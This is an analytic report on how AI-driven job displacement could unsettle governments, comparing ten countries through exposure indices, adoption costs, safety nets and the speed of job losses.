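# Which countries' political stability is most exposed to rapid job losses from AI

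## How AI job losses could become political instability

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do, or help with, much of the work that people do at a computer or on the phone, such as answering customers, writing software, translating and processing claims, and employers have begun to use it for this work. A fast loss of jobs to AI could unsettle governments, some much more than others, because people who lose their income can vote against the government, strike or riot. After earlier economic shocks, some governments lost their majorities and others collapsed. Most discussion of AI job losses, however, covers only how many jobs might be lost and who might lose them.

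Worry about job losses from AI is now mainstream. In July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders warned of "large-scale job displacement", as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*. By August more than 200 people had signed the warning, including 16 winners of the Nobel prize in economics, according to 潘 (2026), in *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告*. The political effects are harder to predict, because a country where AI could do much of the work won't necessarily lose many jobs soon, or have riots if it does.

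### From a lost job to a shaken government

Take a call-center agent in Manila who answers billing questions for an American phone company. She is made up, but her industry isn't. About 1.9 million people in the Philippines worked in outsourced services in 2025, by the figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). (Outsourced services are office work, such as call centers, back-office processing and IT support, that people in one country do for clients in another.) For AI to turn her job into a political problem, roughly the following has to happen:

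1. AI becomes able to do some or all of her tasks.
2. Her employer, or the phone company that pays it, puts the AI to work.
3. She loses her job, or the center stops hiring and her younger sister never gets one.
4. Her household has less to spend, the shops near the call center sell less, and the state collects less tax.
5. A safety net makes up part of the lost income, or fails to.
6. She and others like her blame someone and organize.
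7. The government gives way, adapts or represses.

Any step in this sequence can fail to lead to the next. As an illustration, if each of the six later steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting from the first step to the last would be about 12%. In reality, each step can happen to a greater or lesser degree, and the steps affect one another. For example, falling wages reduce the tax revenue that pays for the safety net just when more people need it.

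### What AI exposure means for one worker

AI exposure is the extent to which current AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job, or in a country's jobs taken together. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates exposure for 141 countries and stresses that its measure does not forecast adoption, wages or net job losses.

The agent's job is exposed to AI in two ways. Automation exposure means AI could do most of a job's tasks and so replace the worker. For example, a chatbot could look up the bill, explain the late fee and close the case. Augmentation exposure means AI could help with some tasks while a person still does the rest, as when a tool suggests replies while the agent calms down a customer whose line is dead. Murugan and colleagues cite an experiment in a large call center where this kind of help raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour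 by 15%.

That may be good news for her. But if the number of calls stays the same, a center whose agents work 15% faster needs about 13% fewer hours of their time. Her job then depends on whether cheaper service brings in more business. The Philippine economist JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, thinks either outcome is possible.

Displacement is the loss of work to AI, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. It becomes a rapid labor shock when workers are displaced faster than they can find comparable work. A worker who has three years to retrain as a medical-claims specialist has better prospects than one who has three months and is competing with 50,000 former colleagues for the same posts.

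Safety-net coverage is the share of people who would actually receive income support after losing a job. The replacement rate is the amount they would receive as a share of their earlier wage. Even a generous law can reach few people. Informal workers, such as street vendors and day laborers, work outside labor law, payroll tax and social insurance, and usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

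People often confuse exposure to AI with job losses, and the mistake is large. Global Issues' *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026) uses exposure estimates by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to describe close to one in five jobs in low-income countries as "lost to AI". The IMF figures describe jobs that AI could affect badly. Treating them as losses ignores how adoption and demand affect whether those jobs disappear.

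### Which links have evidence behind them

There is direct evidence for both the technical ability and its adoption. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, estimated that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks had high automation potential, and the software company Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports both figures, but the article's main point is that Philippine call-center employment rose every year from 2016 through 2025. Punongbayan accepts the growth but cautions that hiring might have been stronger without automation.

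The best evidence on lost work comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. They call the pattern descriptive and don't claim that AI caused all of it, and the gap shrinks when they control for education. In an earlier review, *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues reported effects smaller than 1% in Denmark, so the American pattern may not be typical even among rich countries.

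The gap in the American data opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and layoffs contributed little. A young person who never gets a first job has no dismissal to contest, no severance pay and no workplace in which to meet others in the same position. In most countries, she also can't claim unemployment insurance because she never paid in. Governments can easily overlook this kind of displacement, and it affects an age group that turns up at protests.

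Evidence about lost income is thinner, since no country has yet lost enough jobs to AI to show the effect at scale. But the losses would spread in an ordinary way, because a call-center wage also supports people who don't work in call centers. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, carried a report on an eatery near Manila where nearly all the customers are back-office workers and many of the staff send part of their pay to relatives in other provinces.

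Whether existing safety nets would cover such losses depends partly on how the losses happen. Coakley (2026), in *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, expects AI to hollow jobs out before it eliminates them, and argues that systems built around stable long-term employment are poorly suited to that pattern. The Philippines already offers an example. Ayeng (2026), in *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns*, reports that BPO Employees Solidarity, a new group of outsourcing workers, complains of demotions, wage cuts and the abuse of "floating status", in which workers remain formally employed but have no assignment and no income.

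The same group is the clearest early example of blaming and organizing. In November 2026 it threatened a national work stoppage, the "National Day to Disconnect", unless the government acted on AI-driven job losses. It expected a little over 100 people at its first assembly, in an industry of 1.9 million, so this is a sign of a grievance but hardly yet a movement. Workers elsewhere have directed their demands at employers. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes a rally outside the company's headquarters that put pressure on Google's executives but not on the US government.

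It is unclear how far such efforts will grow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that AI now often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than workers displaced by earlier technology. That seems right for American programmers, but less so for Philippine outsourcing workers, because unions are scarce in their industry, according to People Matters, a human-resources publication.

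People may also blame job losses on the wrong cause. Analysts at Deutsche Bank expected "AI redundancy washing", in which firms would blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*. Proposed American rules against moving call centers abroad could eliminate the Manila agent's job without any AI, while a worker whom AI did replace may blame foreigners or the last trade deal. What people believe caused the losses matters more for politics than what payroll data show. These beliefs aren't arbitrary, though. In the survey research of *What is Work For?* (2026), people felt most at risk in the occupations where preliminary evidence suggests that automation might occur.

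The evidence for the last step, from organized anger to a change in government, is almost entirely by analogy. No government has clearly fallen over AI job losses yet, so the evidence comes from factory closures, price spikes, debt crises and earlier machines. Even people who worry about AI rarely explain this step. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments in public debates about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that disruption will outpace institutions, but only one who argued that abandoned workers will push society toward revolution or authoritarian rule.

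The analogy may fail because workers displaced by AI could have less leverage than factory workers in earlier shocks, who could stop production and whose taxes the state needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people largely because they depended on people's participation, and that this pressure weakens as AI takes over the work. The organizers in Manila want to show that the digital economy can't run without them. If it can by the time they stop work, the stoppage would mostly give clients a reason to switch to AI sooner. Workers would then have many grievances but less power to act on them, so governments might find repression or neglect easier than concessions.

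### Three kinds of political instability

"Instability" covers events that have little in common, and a country's risk looks quite different depending on which of them one means.

Social unrest means protests, riots and large strikes aimed at a government or its policies. In June 2024 young Kenyans protested against a bill that would have raised taxes, and some of them broke into parliament. Dozens of people died. President William Ruto dropped the bill and later dismissed most of the cabinet, but stayed in office.

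Voters can turn sharply to anti-establishment parties without disorder. In Germany's February 2025 election, the far-right Alternative for Germany roughly doubled its vote share, to about 21%, and became the second-largest party in parliament. The count and the handover to a new chancellor were orderly.

Breakdown means an irregular change of government or civil conflict. In Bangladesh in 2024, students began protesting against quotas for government jobs. Security forces killed hundreds of people, the protests grew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country in August. The protests began over access to secure work, which is some reason to take jobs seriously as a trigger for unrest. The case also shows that unrest can lead to breakdown when a government responds with force.

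None of the three cases had anything to do with AI, but they show why a country can be very exposed to one kind of instability and barely exposed to another. Much depends on how people can act on a grievance. If the call-center agent lived in Germany, she could vote for a party that promised to punish the establishment, and the civil service and army would keep working whoever won. In China she would have no such vote, so an electoral upset there is close to impossible, and discontent can surface only as local protest. In the Philippines she can march, and she can vote for an outsider in the 2028 presidential election. Breakdown depends less on her than on whether soldiers, police and rival politicians stay loyal during mass protests.

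### Why high AI exposure need not mean high political risk

Murugan and colleagues score countries by the average exposure of their occupations. Luxembourg scores highest, at 0.37, and Burundi lowest, at 0.14, yet Luxembourg has the lower risk of a coup. Exposure is higher where more people do office work, which is more common in wealthy countries, and these tend to have firmer institutions and more money for people out of work. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones.

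The same job losses also do more harm in some countries than in others. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against applying one country's estimate of the harm from automation everywhere, because German results show less harm and countries differ in social insurance, health care and labor relations.

Domestic job figures don't include remittances, the money that people working abroad send to their families at home. Tajikistan's direct exposure is only 0.222, but remittances equaled 47.9% of its economic output in 2024, and most of them come from Russia, where jobs are more exposed. Tajikistan's figure rises to 0.300 once Murugan and colleagues account for remittances. A Tajik family could lose its income because an employer in Moscow adopted AI, and Tajikistan's government would have no say in that decision.

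Poorer countries may also experience AI's disruption before its benefits. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) finds that gaps in digital access produce this order. According to a summary of the study in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, workers in roles that AI could automate are often already online, while many whom it could help lack reliable internet. According to the paper, standard measures also overstate AI's impact in developing countries, where people with the same job title do less analytical work. The exposed group there may therefore be smaller than those measures suggest, but its workers may still lose out before others benefit.

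### The comparison countries

Ten countries between them cover the main routes from AI to political trouble, and the main defenses against it.

- The Philippines earns heavily from both outsourced services and remittances, so AI could cut its foreign income in two ways.
- India has a huge outsourcing industry, but office and knowledge work makes up only 14% of its employment, so a shock could be severe in Bengaluru and barely visible in national averages.
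- Pakistan has low direct exposure but relies on remittances and has repeatedly needed IMF loans, which leaves its government little to spend in a crisis.
- Kenya wants online and call-center work for its young, educated workforce, the same sort of people who filled the streets in 2024.
- South Africa had unemployment above 30% before any AI shock, though state grants reach millions of poor households.
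- Jamaica is small enough for a few call-center closures to matter nationally, and its women are far more exposed than its men (0.317 against 0.228).
- Tajikistan is the extreme case of dependence on wages that migrants earn abroad.
- The United States has the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs, and its companies buy much of the office work that poorer countries sell.
- Germany combines very high exposure (0.333) with a strong safety net, so it offers a test of how much a cushion can do.
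- China lacks the comparable occupational data that Murugan and colleagues needed, but it is too large to leave out, and it shows what job losses might do where voters can't remove the government.

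## How a country's exposure to AI is measured

To calculate a country's exposure to AI, researchers rate how well AI could do each task in a job, average those ratings to score each occupation, and then average the occupation scores, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people. Most national exposure figures come from some version of this calculation and share its weaknesses.

### From tasks to a national score

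Suppose an office clerk has three tasks, and raters score each one from 0 (AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do all of it). They give 0.8 to entering forms, 0.7 to answering routine letters and 0.3 to maintaining a paper archive. The occupation's score is the average, (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.6.

Murugan and colleagues calculate the national figure from such occupation scores:

n = Σ(c·e) / Σc

Here n is the country's exposure, c is the number of people who work in an occupation, e is that occupation's score, and Σ means adding up over all occupations. An invented country with a million workers and three occupations would look like this:

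| Occupation | Workers (c) | Score (e) | c·e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 600,000 | 0.1 | 60,000 |
| Shop workers | 300,000 | 0.3 | 90,000 |
| Office clerks | 100,000 | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 210,000 |

Dividing 210,000 by 1,000,000 gives n = 0.21, which is close to India's real score of 0.217.

The clerks are a tenth of the workforce but contribute as much to the total as all the farmers. If 100,000 farmers moved into clerical jobs, n would rise to 0.26 without AI getting any better. A similar shift happens as countries grow richer.

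The average also doesn't show who is exposed. A second country where all million workers have jobs that score 0.21 would have the same average, but nobody there would have a job that AI could mostly do. In the first country, 100,000 clerks have such jobs, and they probably live in the same few cities. The first country's government would have much more to fear. An average of 0.21 doesn't mean that 21% of jobs are at risk in either country.

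### Where the task scores come from

Murugan and colleagues took their occupation scores from the ILO–NASK index. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, built the index with NASK, a Polish national research institute. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues presented it in *Generative AI and jobs* (2025).

The index uses Polish data because Poland's occupational classification lists nearly 30,000 tasks, while the international one gives little detail about what workers do. The researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of these tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the corrected ratings to predict scores for the remaining tasks. The index now covers 427 of the 436 occupations in the international classification.

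Nobody timed an AI doing the tasks, so the scores are informed opinions about what is technically feasible. Murugan and colleagues define exposure as working time that AI could save, which is more precise than the ratings can support. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that AI could save 60% of a clerk's hours.

To separate automation from augmentation, the index uses the spread of task scores as well as their mean. Consider two invented jobs with four tasks each:

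- A payroll clerk's tasks score 0.55, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 0.04.
- An office manager's tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is again 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.35.

AI could do much of each of the payroll clerk's tasks. It could do almost all of half the manager's tasks but little of the other half, so the manager would still have work to do. The index uses this distinction to sort occupations into six categories: not exposed, minimal exposure, and four "gradients" of rising exposure. Occupations in gradient 1 have a low mean exposure across tasks and a wide spread, while those in gradient 4 have a high mean and a narrow spread. Gradients 1 and 2 correspond roughly to augmentation exposure, and gradients 3 and 4 to automation exposure.

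There is some evidence that the spread of exposure across a worker's tasks matters. *Disruption without Dividend?*, by Gmyrek and colleagues, cites a study of US data by Hampole and colleagues (2025), which found that demand for labor fell when workers' tasks were more exposed on average, but rose when exposure was spread less evenly across those tasks. Workers with a wide spread can still lose their jobs, however. If AI takes over half of an office manager's work, a company with two offices might decide that one manager can run both.

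*Generative AI and Jobs* estimates that about a quarter of workers worldwide are in an occupation with some exposure, but 3.3% of employment is in gradient 4, the highest exposure category.

Older estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are much higher. In January 2024, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. They scored each occupation by how much the abilities it requires overlap with those of AI, which is a looser test than whether AI can do the tasks. They then used features of the job, such as responsibility for other people's safety, to judge whether AI would be more likely to help workers or replace them. People still quote these numbers, but they are now mostly of historical interest.

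### National averages for 141 countries

In July 2026, Murugan and colleagues published estimates that combine the ILO–NASK scores with employment counts for 40 groups of occupations in 141 countries.

Luxembourg has the highest score because of its banks and funds. Professionals and associate professionals in business and administration account for 39% of its total. In Burundi, which has the lowest score, 69% of the total comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers. AI can barely do their work, so each adds very little to the score, but there are a great many of them. In any very poor country, a large part of the score comes from workers like these and has little to do with displacement.

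The share of workers in white-collar jobs (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. National income per person explains 77%. Ranking countries by exposure therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by white-collar share. Murugan and colleagues found that their exposure scores predicted a country's AI use well on their own, but added almost nothing to a prediction that already included income and white-collar share. The task ratings are more useful for finding which workers within a country are exposed.

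One such difference is that women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. In the Philippines, the scores are 0.296 for women and 0.221 for men. India and Pakistan are among the exceptions. In Pakistan, women score 0.197 and men 0.234, because many women there still work in agriculture or household enterprises. Job losses from AI would probably fall mostly on women in Manila and on men in Karachi.

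Counting the jobs exposed to AI can also understate the wages at risk. White-collar workers hold 14% of jobs in India but earn 30% of all wages, while in the United States they hold 61% of jobs and earn 74% of wages. Losing an office job in India therefore removes much more than an average wage from the economy.

The ranking hardly changes with the choice of task scores. Murugan and colleagues recalculated it with two other sets, both built on American occupational data, and the rank correlations with the original were 0.99. The employment data are a bigger concern. Most counts are from 2024 or 2025, but the oldest date from 2009, and the 40 occupational groups are so broad that lawyers and musicians share one. Somalia scores 0.259 and the Philippines 0.252, yet AI is unlikely to be able to do more of the work in Somalia than in the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-center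 services. Differences of a few hundredths therefore probably mean little.

The method also gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so a software engineer in New Delhi counts the same as one in San Francisco.

### Why disruption may come first

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek and colleagues, March 2026) applies the same index to 135 countries that together have two-thirds of the world's employment. It reports the share of jobs in exposed occupations instead of an average score. About 32% of jobs in high-income countries are in gradients 1 to 4, compared with about 15% in low-income countries. Most of that gap comes from gradients 3 and 4. The share of jobs that AI could augment differs much less between rich and poor countries.

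On these figures, poorer countries seem to have nearly as much to gain from AI as richer ones and much less to lose, but the figures don't account for internet access, which workers need to benefit from AI. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore divided the exposed workers in 49 countries into those with and without access. Where surveys had no question about the internet, they predicted access using a model that was right 83% of the time, based on personal details such as age, education and occupation, and national figures such as electricity supply.

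Adjusting for internet access makes the balance of AI's benefits and risks look much worse for poor countries. Of 442 million jobs that AI could augment, 67 million belong to people without internet access. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, for example, but only 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau are. By contrast, 13% of college graduates in low-income countries have jobs that AI could automate, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. This is the evidence for the claim that AI could disrupt poor countries before it benefits them.

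The claim is plausible, but it rests on a rough measure. The surveys recorded whether a household has internet or whether a person uses a phone or computer outside work. But a bank with internet access can use AI to replace a teller who has none at home. Home internet access is therefore a reasonable guide to who can benefit from AI but a weaker guide to who might lose a job to it, and it may understate the number of people at risk.

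Poor countries have few automatable jobs, but these are among their best. They are mostly office jobs, often in the formal economy, and the workers tend to be younger and more educated, and are disproportionately women. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many women and school leavers a way into stable employment. Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does this work before poorer countries have created the jobs, so people would lose these opportunities without anyone being laid off.

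In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Losing jobs in these fields could greatly disappoint a student in Nairobi who expected to get one, even if the national exposure score barely changed.

Standard scores appear to overstate exposure in poor countries. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries use computers less and do less analysis, even in highly exposed occupations. When they recalculated exposure from what people do at work, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

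This correction surely moves scores in the right direction, but it has two problems. Many of the surveys from poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, and computers have spread a good deal since then. The correction also lowers a country's score when its office workers do less analysis, which makes sense for augmentation, since AI offers less help to someone who has little analysis to do, but less sense for automation. A clerk who copies figures between forms all day does no analysis and is still easy to replace, as long as the forms are digital.

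### Why the published numbers differ

In its annual World Development Report, the World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, where AI could complement a further 16.2%. These estimates aren't independent support for the findings above, because the World Bank adapted them from the work of Gmyrek and colleagues. If the Polish raters and experts made a systematic mistake, it affects all three sets of national figures.

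Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, took a different route. They had a language model judge 18,797 work tasks, from an American list, separately for each of 124 countries. For each pair the model had to decide whether technology already available in ordinary workplaces there could take over a substantial part of the task at a reasonable cost. The share of tasks that passed ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. (The South Sudanese figure matches the global share of jobs in gradient 4 only by coincidence.)

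China's 61.6% and the World Bank's 14.2% for rich countries measure very different things. Garg and colleagues included industrial robots and ordinary software as well as AI. They also counted each task once, however many people do it, so a rare laboratory procedure carries as much weight as driving a truck. A task could qualify even if people would remain central to it.

| Source | What it measures | Results | Best use |
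|---|---|---|---|
| Murugan and colleagues | Average task score of all workers | 0.14 (Burundi) to 0.37 (Luxembourg) | Comparing whole economies |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Share of jobs in any exposed occupation | About 15% in low-income and 32% in high-income countries | Estimating how many workers AI could affect at all |
| World Bank | Share of jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% in low- and middle-income and 14.2% in high-income countries | Estimating how many workers AI could replace |
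| Garg and colleagues | Share of tasks that any current technology could largely or partly take over | 3.3% (South Sudan) to 61.6% (China) | Judging how far local conditions permit automation |

The World Bank's measure is the most useful of these for assessing political risk, because people who might lose a whole job have more reason to protest than people who might lose a few tasks. However, it is available only as an average for groups of countries.

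The main contribution of Garg and colleagues is to show how much exposure depends on local conditions. In low-income countries, 43% of the task judgments would have been "exposed" under American conditions but were not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. For example, a land registry can't automate title checks if its records are on paper and only a few officials have the knowledge the checks require.

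They also found that, among tasks that technology could take over, poorer countries have a larger share where it would mainly replace the worker. Gmyrek and colleagues found that poorer countries have relatively more augmentation exposure. These findings can both be true, because a tool that could help a worker in principle will not do so where the equipment, training and management are missing. Both studies also found that clerical work is exposed even in the poorest countries. Because they used quite different methods, this is one of the more reliable findings in the literature.

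Still, the judgments came from a small language model that was given a one-line description of each task and the name of a country. A second model gave the same answer on whether a task was exposed in only 75% of cases. But country-specific scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores in 11 of 12 countries in one test, and they improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 countries in another, so they evidently reflect something about local conditions. I would trust the scores on broad differences between rich and poor countries, but not on whether China belongs at the top.

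### Scores for the comparison countries

The table lists the ten comparison countries by Murugan and colleagues' scores. The last two columns show whether Gmyrek and colleagues included each country in their main study and in the internet analysis, the source of the evidence for early disruption.

| Country | Average exposure | In the 135-country study | In the internet analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
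| Germany | 0.333 | Yes | No |
| United States | 0.323 | Yes | Yes, from survey data |
| Jamaica | 0.266 | No | No |
| Philippines | 0.252 | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | 0.225 | Yes | Yes, with predicted access |
| Tajikistan | 0.222 | Yes | No |
| India | 0.217 | Yes | Yes, with predicted access |
| Kenya | 0.199 | Yes | No |
| China | No data | No | No |
| South Africa | No data | No | No |

Germany and the United States are clearly more exposed than the other six countries with scores, and Jamaica and the Philippines come next. The differences between Pakistan, Tajikistan and India are too small to interpret. All the scores cover only work done inside a country, so they leave out the wages that Tajik migrants earn in Russia. They also don't distinguish an Indian programmer with American clients from one who works for an Indian bank.

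The internet analysis includes only three of the ten countries, and for India and Pakistan it relies on predicted internet access. The idea that disruption will come before benefits therefore describes developing countries in general, and nobody has shown that it holds for the Philippines or Kenya.

The 61.6% from Garg and colleagues can't fill the gap in the data for China, because it counts tasks instead of workers and includes factory robots. The white-collar share predicts the exposure score so well that someone with a detailed Chinese labor survey could produce a decent estimate fairly easily. Murugan and colleagues suggest that others try this. The same approach should work for South Africa, but until someone does it, any exposure score for either country is a guess.

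### Are the scores out of date?

The ILO–NASK index's scores almost certainly understate how much office work AI can now do. The index appeared in 2025, so its raters probably had in mind the chatbots of 2024 or early 2025. As of late 2026, AI systems can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and companies have started to use them this way. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, 24% of American firms and 10% of firms in six developing countries used AI agents or had AI automate a workflow.

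Improvements in AI change countries' exposure scores more than their ranking. Suppose the score for clerks in the invented country rises from 0.6 to 0.9 because AI improves. The national score rises from 0.21 to 0.24. In a country where clerks made up 60% of the workforce, the same improvement would add 0.18. Better office AI therefore widens the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries without changing their order much. Updating the index also changed occupations' relative scores only modestly. The World Bank reports a correlation of 0.91 between the ILO's 2023 and 2025 scores, although AI improved a great deal between those years.

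Better AI could turn augmentable jobs into automatable ones. A job counts as augmentable when AI can do some of its tasks well and others badly. As AI gets better at the difficult tasks, the mean of the job's task scores rises and their spread narrows, which moves the job toward gradients 3 and 4. In low- and middle-income countries, 16.2% of jobs are augmentable and 4.5% are automatable. If a quarter of the augmentable jobs became automatable, the automatable share would nearly double, to about 8.6%. No published estimate seems to track this movement, although it may be the most important thing to know about exposure in poorer countries.

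Progress in robotics could change the ranking too, because most people in poor countries do physical work. The World Bank modeled two paths to 2035. In the moderate one, exposure of the occupations that AI doesn't yet affect grows by 2.5% a year, and a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries become exposed. In the advanced one, AI becomes able to do routine physical work, and more than half of those countries' jobs become exposed. The moderate path seems slow compared with the past year's progress. The advanced one requires machines that can do the work and also cost little enough to compete with very low wages.

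Garg and colleagues used a newer standard, asking about workplaces in 2026. But they told their model to ignore frontier research and isolated pilots and to consider only what typical employers could deploy, so their figures are deliberately conservative about what AI can do and may soon be out of date.

Some economists think exposure scores mislead in the other direction. Averaging assumes that each task AI takes over removes a proportionate piece of the job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), whom Murugan and colleagues cite among the critics, question this because tasks often depend on one another. If the law requires a person to sign each insurance decision, a clerk whose job is 90% automatable is still needed, and may even become more valuable because the rest of the work can't be completed without the signature. That requirement would protect the job even as AI improved, but a change in the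 law could suddenly end the protection.

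## How quickly exposure turns into lost jobs

A required signature is one of several things that can keep a person employed after AI can do most of the job. Before replacing a worker, an employer also has to find AI cheaper, trust its output and reorganize the work around it. These obstacles largely determine whether displacement takes two years, takes twenty or never happens.

### Cost, and why low wages protect only some workers

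Besides the cost of running an AI, an employer pays to connect it to the company's records, check its output and deal with its mistakes. Let w be the monthly cost of a worker, a the monthly cost of running an AI that does the same work, v the monthly cost of checking it, and F the one-off cost of setting it up. The employer saves w − a − v each month and recovers the setup cost after F / (w − a − v) months.

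Two hypothetical call-center agents in Manila earn the same wage. One costs a local bank $500 a month. The other works for an outsourcing company, which charges an American phone company $1,600 a month to cover her wage, the office, supervisors and profit. In this example, AI could do either job for $200 a month, plus $200 for checking, after a setup cost of $3,600 per agent.

- The bank would save $100 a month and need three years to recover the setup cost.
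- The phone company would save $1,200 a month and need three months.

The bank would probably wait, which is how low wages slow adoption by domestic employers. The phone company compares AI with the outsourcer's price, so the agent's low wage does little to protect her job. But if the phone company also employs American agents at $4,000 a month, it gains more by replacing them first. The bank's agent could still be replaced later, because if the costs of running and checking the AI halved, the bank would recover its setup cost in a year.

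### Other obstacles between a task and a lost job

The cost of checking AI's work depends on how reliable the AI is and how much a mistake matters. A system that answers 98% of billing questions correctly still gets 20,000 in every million wrong. A phone company might accept that error rate, but a hospital could not accept it for drug doses. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the bun (checking and supervision) grows as the meat (the rest of the work) shrinks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

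Companies also need time to reorganize. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in non-experimental studies of AI's introduction. Even when AI clearly saves time, managers may not cut staff. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks they keep people partly to share blame and partly to avoid guilt. Such motives probably matter less when a company is losing money.

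Labor law can slow layoffs, but it may shift the losses to people looking for their first job. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites French evidence that employers hired fewer young workers into permanent posts in highly exposed jobs and ended fewer of their contracts.

Finally, a cheaper service may attract enough new business to save the jobs. If AI cuts the labor needed to translate a page by 60%, customers must order 2.5 times as many pages to keep translators' total hours the same. Customers on online freelance platforms evidently didn't, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily substituted skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10%. For employment to hold steady,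 customers would then have to buy ten times as much. That may happen with software, but few people would want ten times as much phone support.

### How speed changes the arithmetic

Suppose a country has 50 million jobs, about as many as the Philippines, and AI displaces 4.5% of them, or 2.25 million. The World Bank considers that share of jobs automatable in low- and middle-income countries. Nobody has forecast such a loss, but its effect would depend heavily on how quickly the jobs disappeared.

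| | Over ten years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs displaced each year | 225,000 | 1,125,000 |
| As a share of normal layoffs, at the American rate | 4% | 19% |
| As a share of new jobs needed anyway, if the labor force grows by 2% a year | 23% | 113% |

The layoff comparison uses US figures for September 2026, when employers laid off 1% of workers. At that monthly rate, a country with 50 million jobs would have 6 million layoffs a year. In October, American employers hired 5.4 million people while 5.2 million left or lost their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Even the two-year case looks manageable compared with turnover on that scale.

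Job displacement within two years looks much less manageable in a young, poor country. If the labor force grows by 2% a year, an economy with 50 million jobs already needs a million extra jobs annually, and the displacement would more than double that number. The displaced workers would mostly come from formal office jobs, which are scarce. If only 15 million of the 50 million jobs were formal, AI would remove 15% of them in two years.

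Speed also determines who loses out, because slow displacement mainly hurts people trying to enter these jobs, while rapid displacement puts established workers out of work too. Suppose a fifth of the 2.25 million people in automatable jobs quit or retire each year, leaving 450,000 vacancies in the first year. (American workers quit faster than that, at about 2% a month.) In the ten-year case, employers can cut 225,000 jobs that year by leaving half the vacancies unfilled. Nobody is laid off, but newcomers find half as many openings. In the two-year case, employers would have to lay off 675,000 people in the first year even if they stopped hiring altogether.

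### What has happened to young American workers

So far, the American evidence resembles the slow case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This is the 19% gap mentioned earlier (89 is 19% less than 110), and it was 15% a year before.

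Job losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to help them work. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because a general hiring slump would not obviously produce it.

Other researchers have found a similar decline in public data but disagree about its size and cause. Meng and Chen compared how young workers fared in exposed industries and in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. On this measure, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16% by the end of 2025. The gap was about 12% in a household survey, but 2% when the researchers weighted the data differently.

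They also found declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. Employment of older workers in exposed jobs fell both times too, whereas this time it seems to have held up. Still, young office workers evidently suffer whenever firms hire cautiously, whatever the reason.

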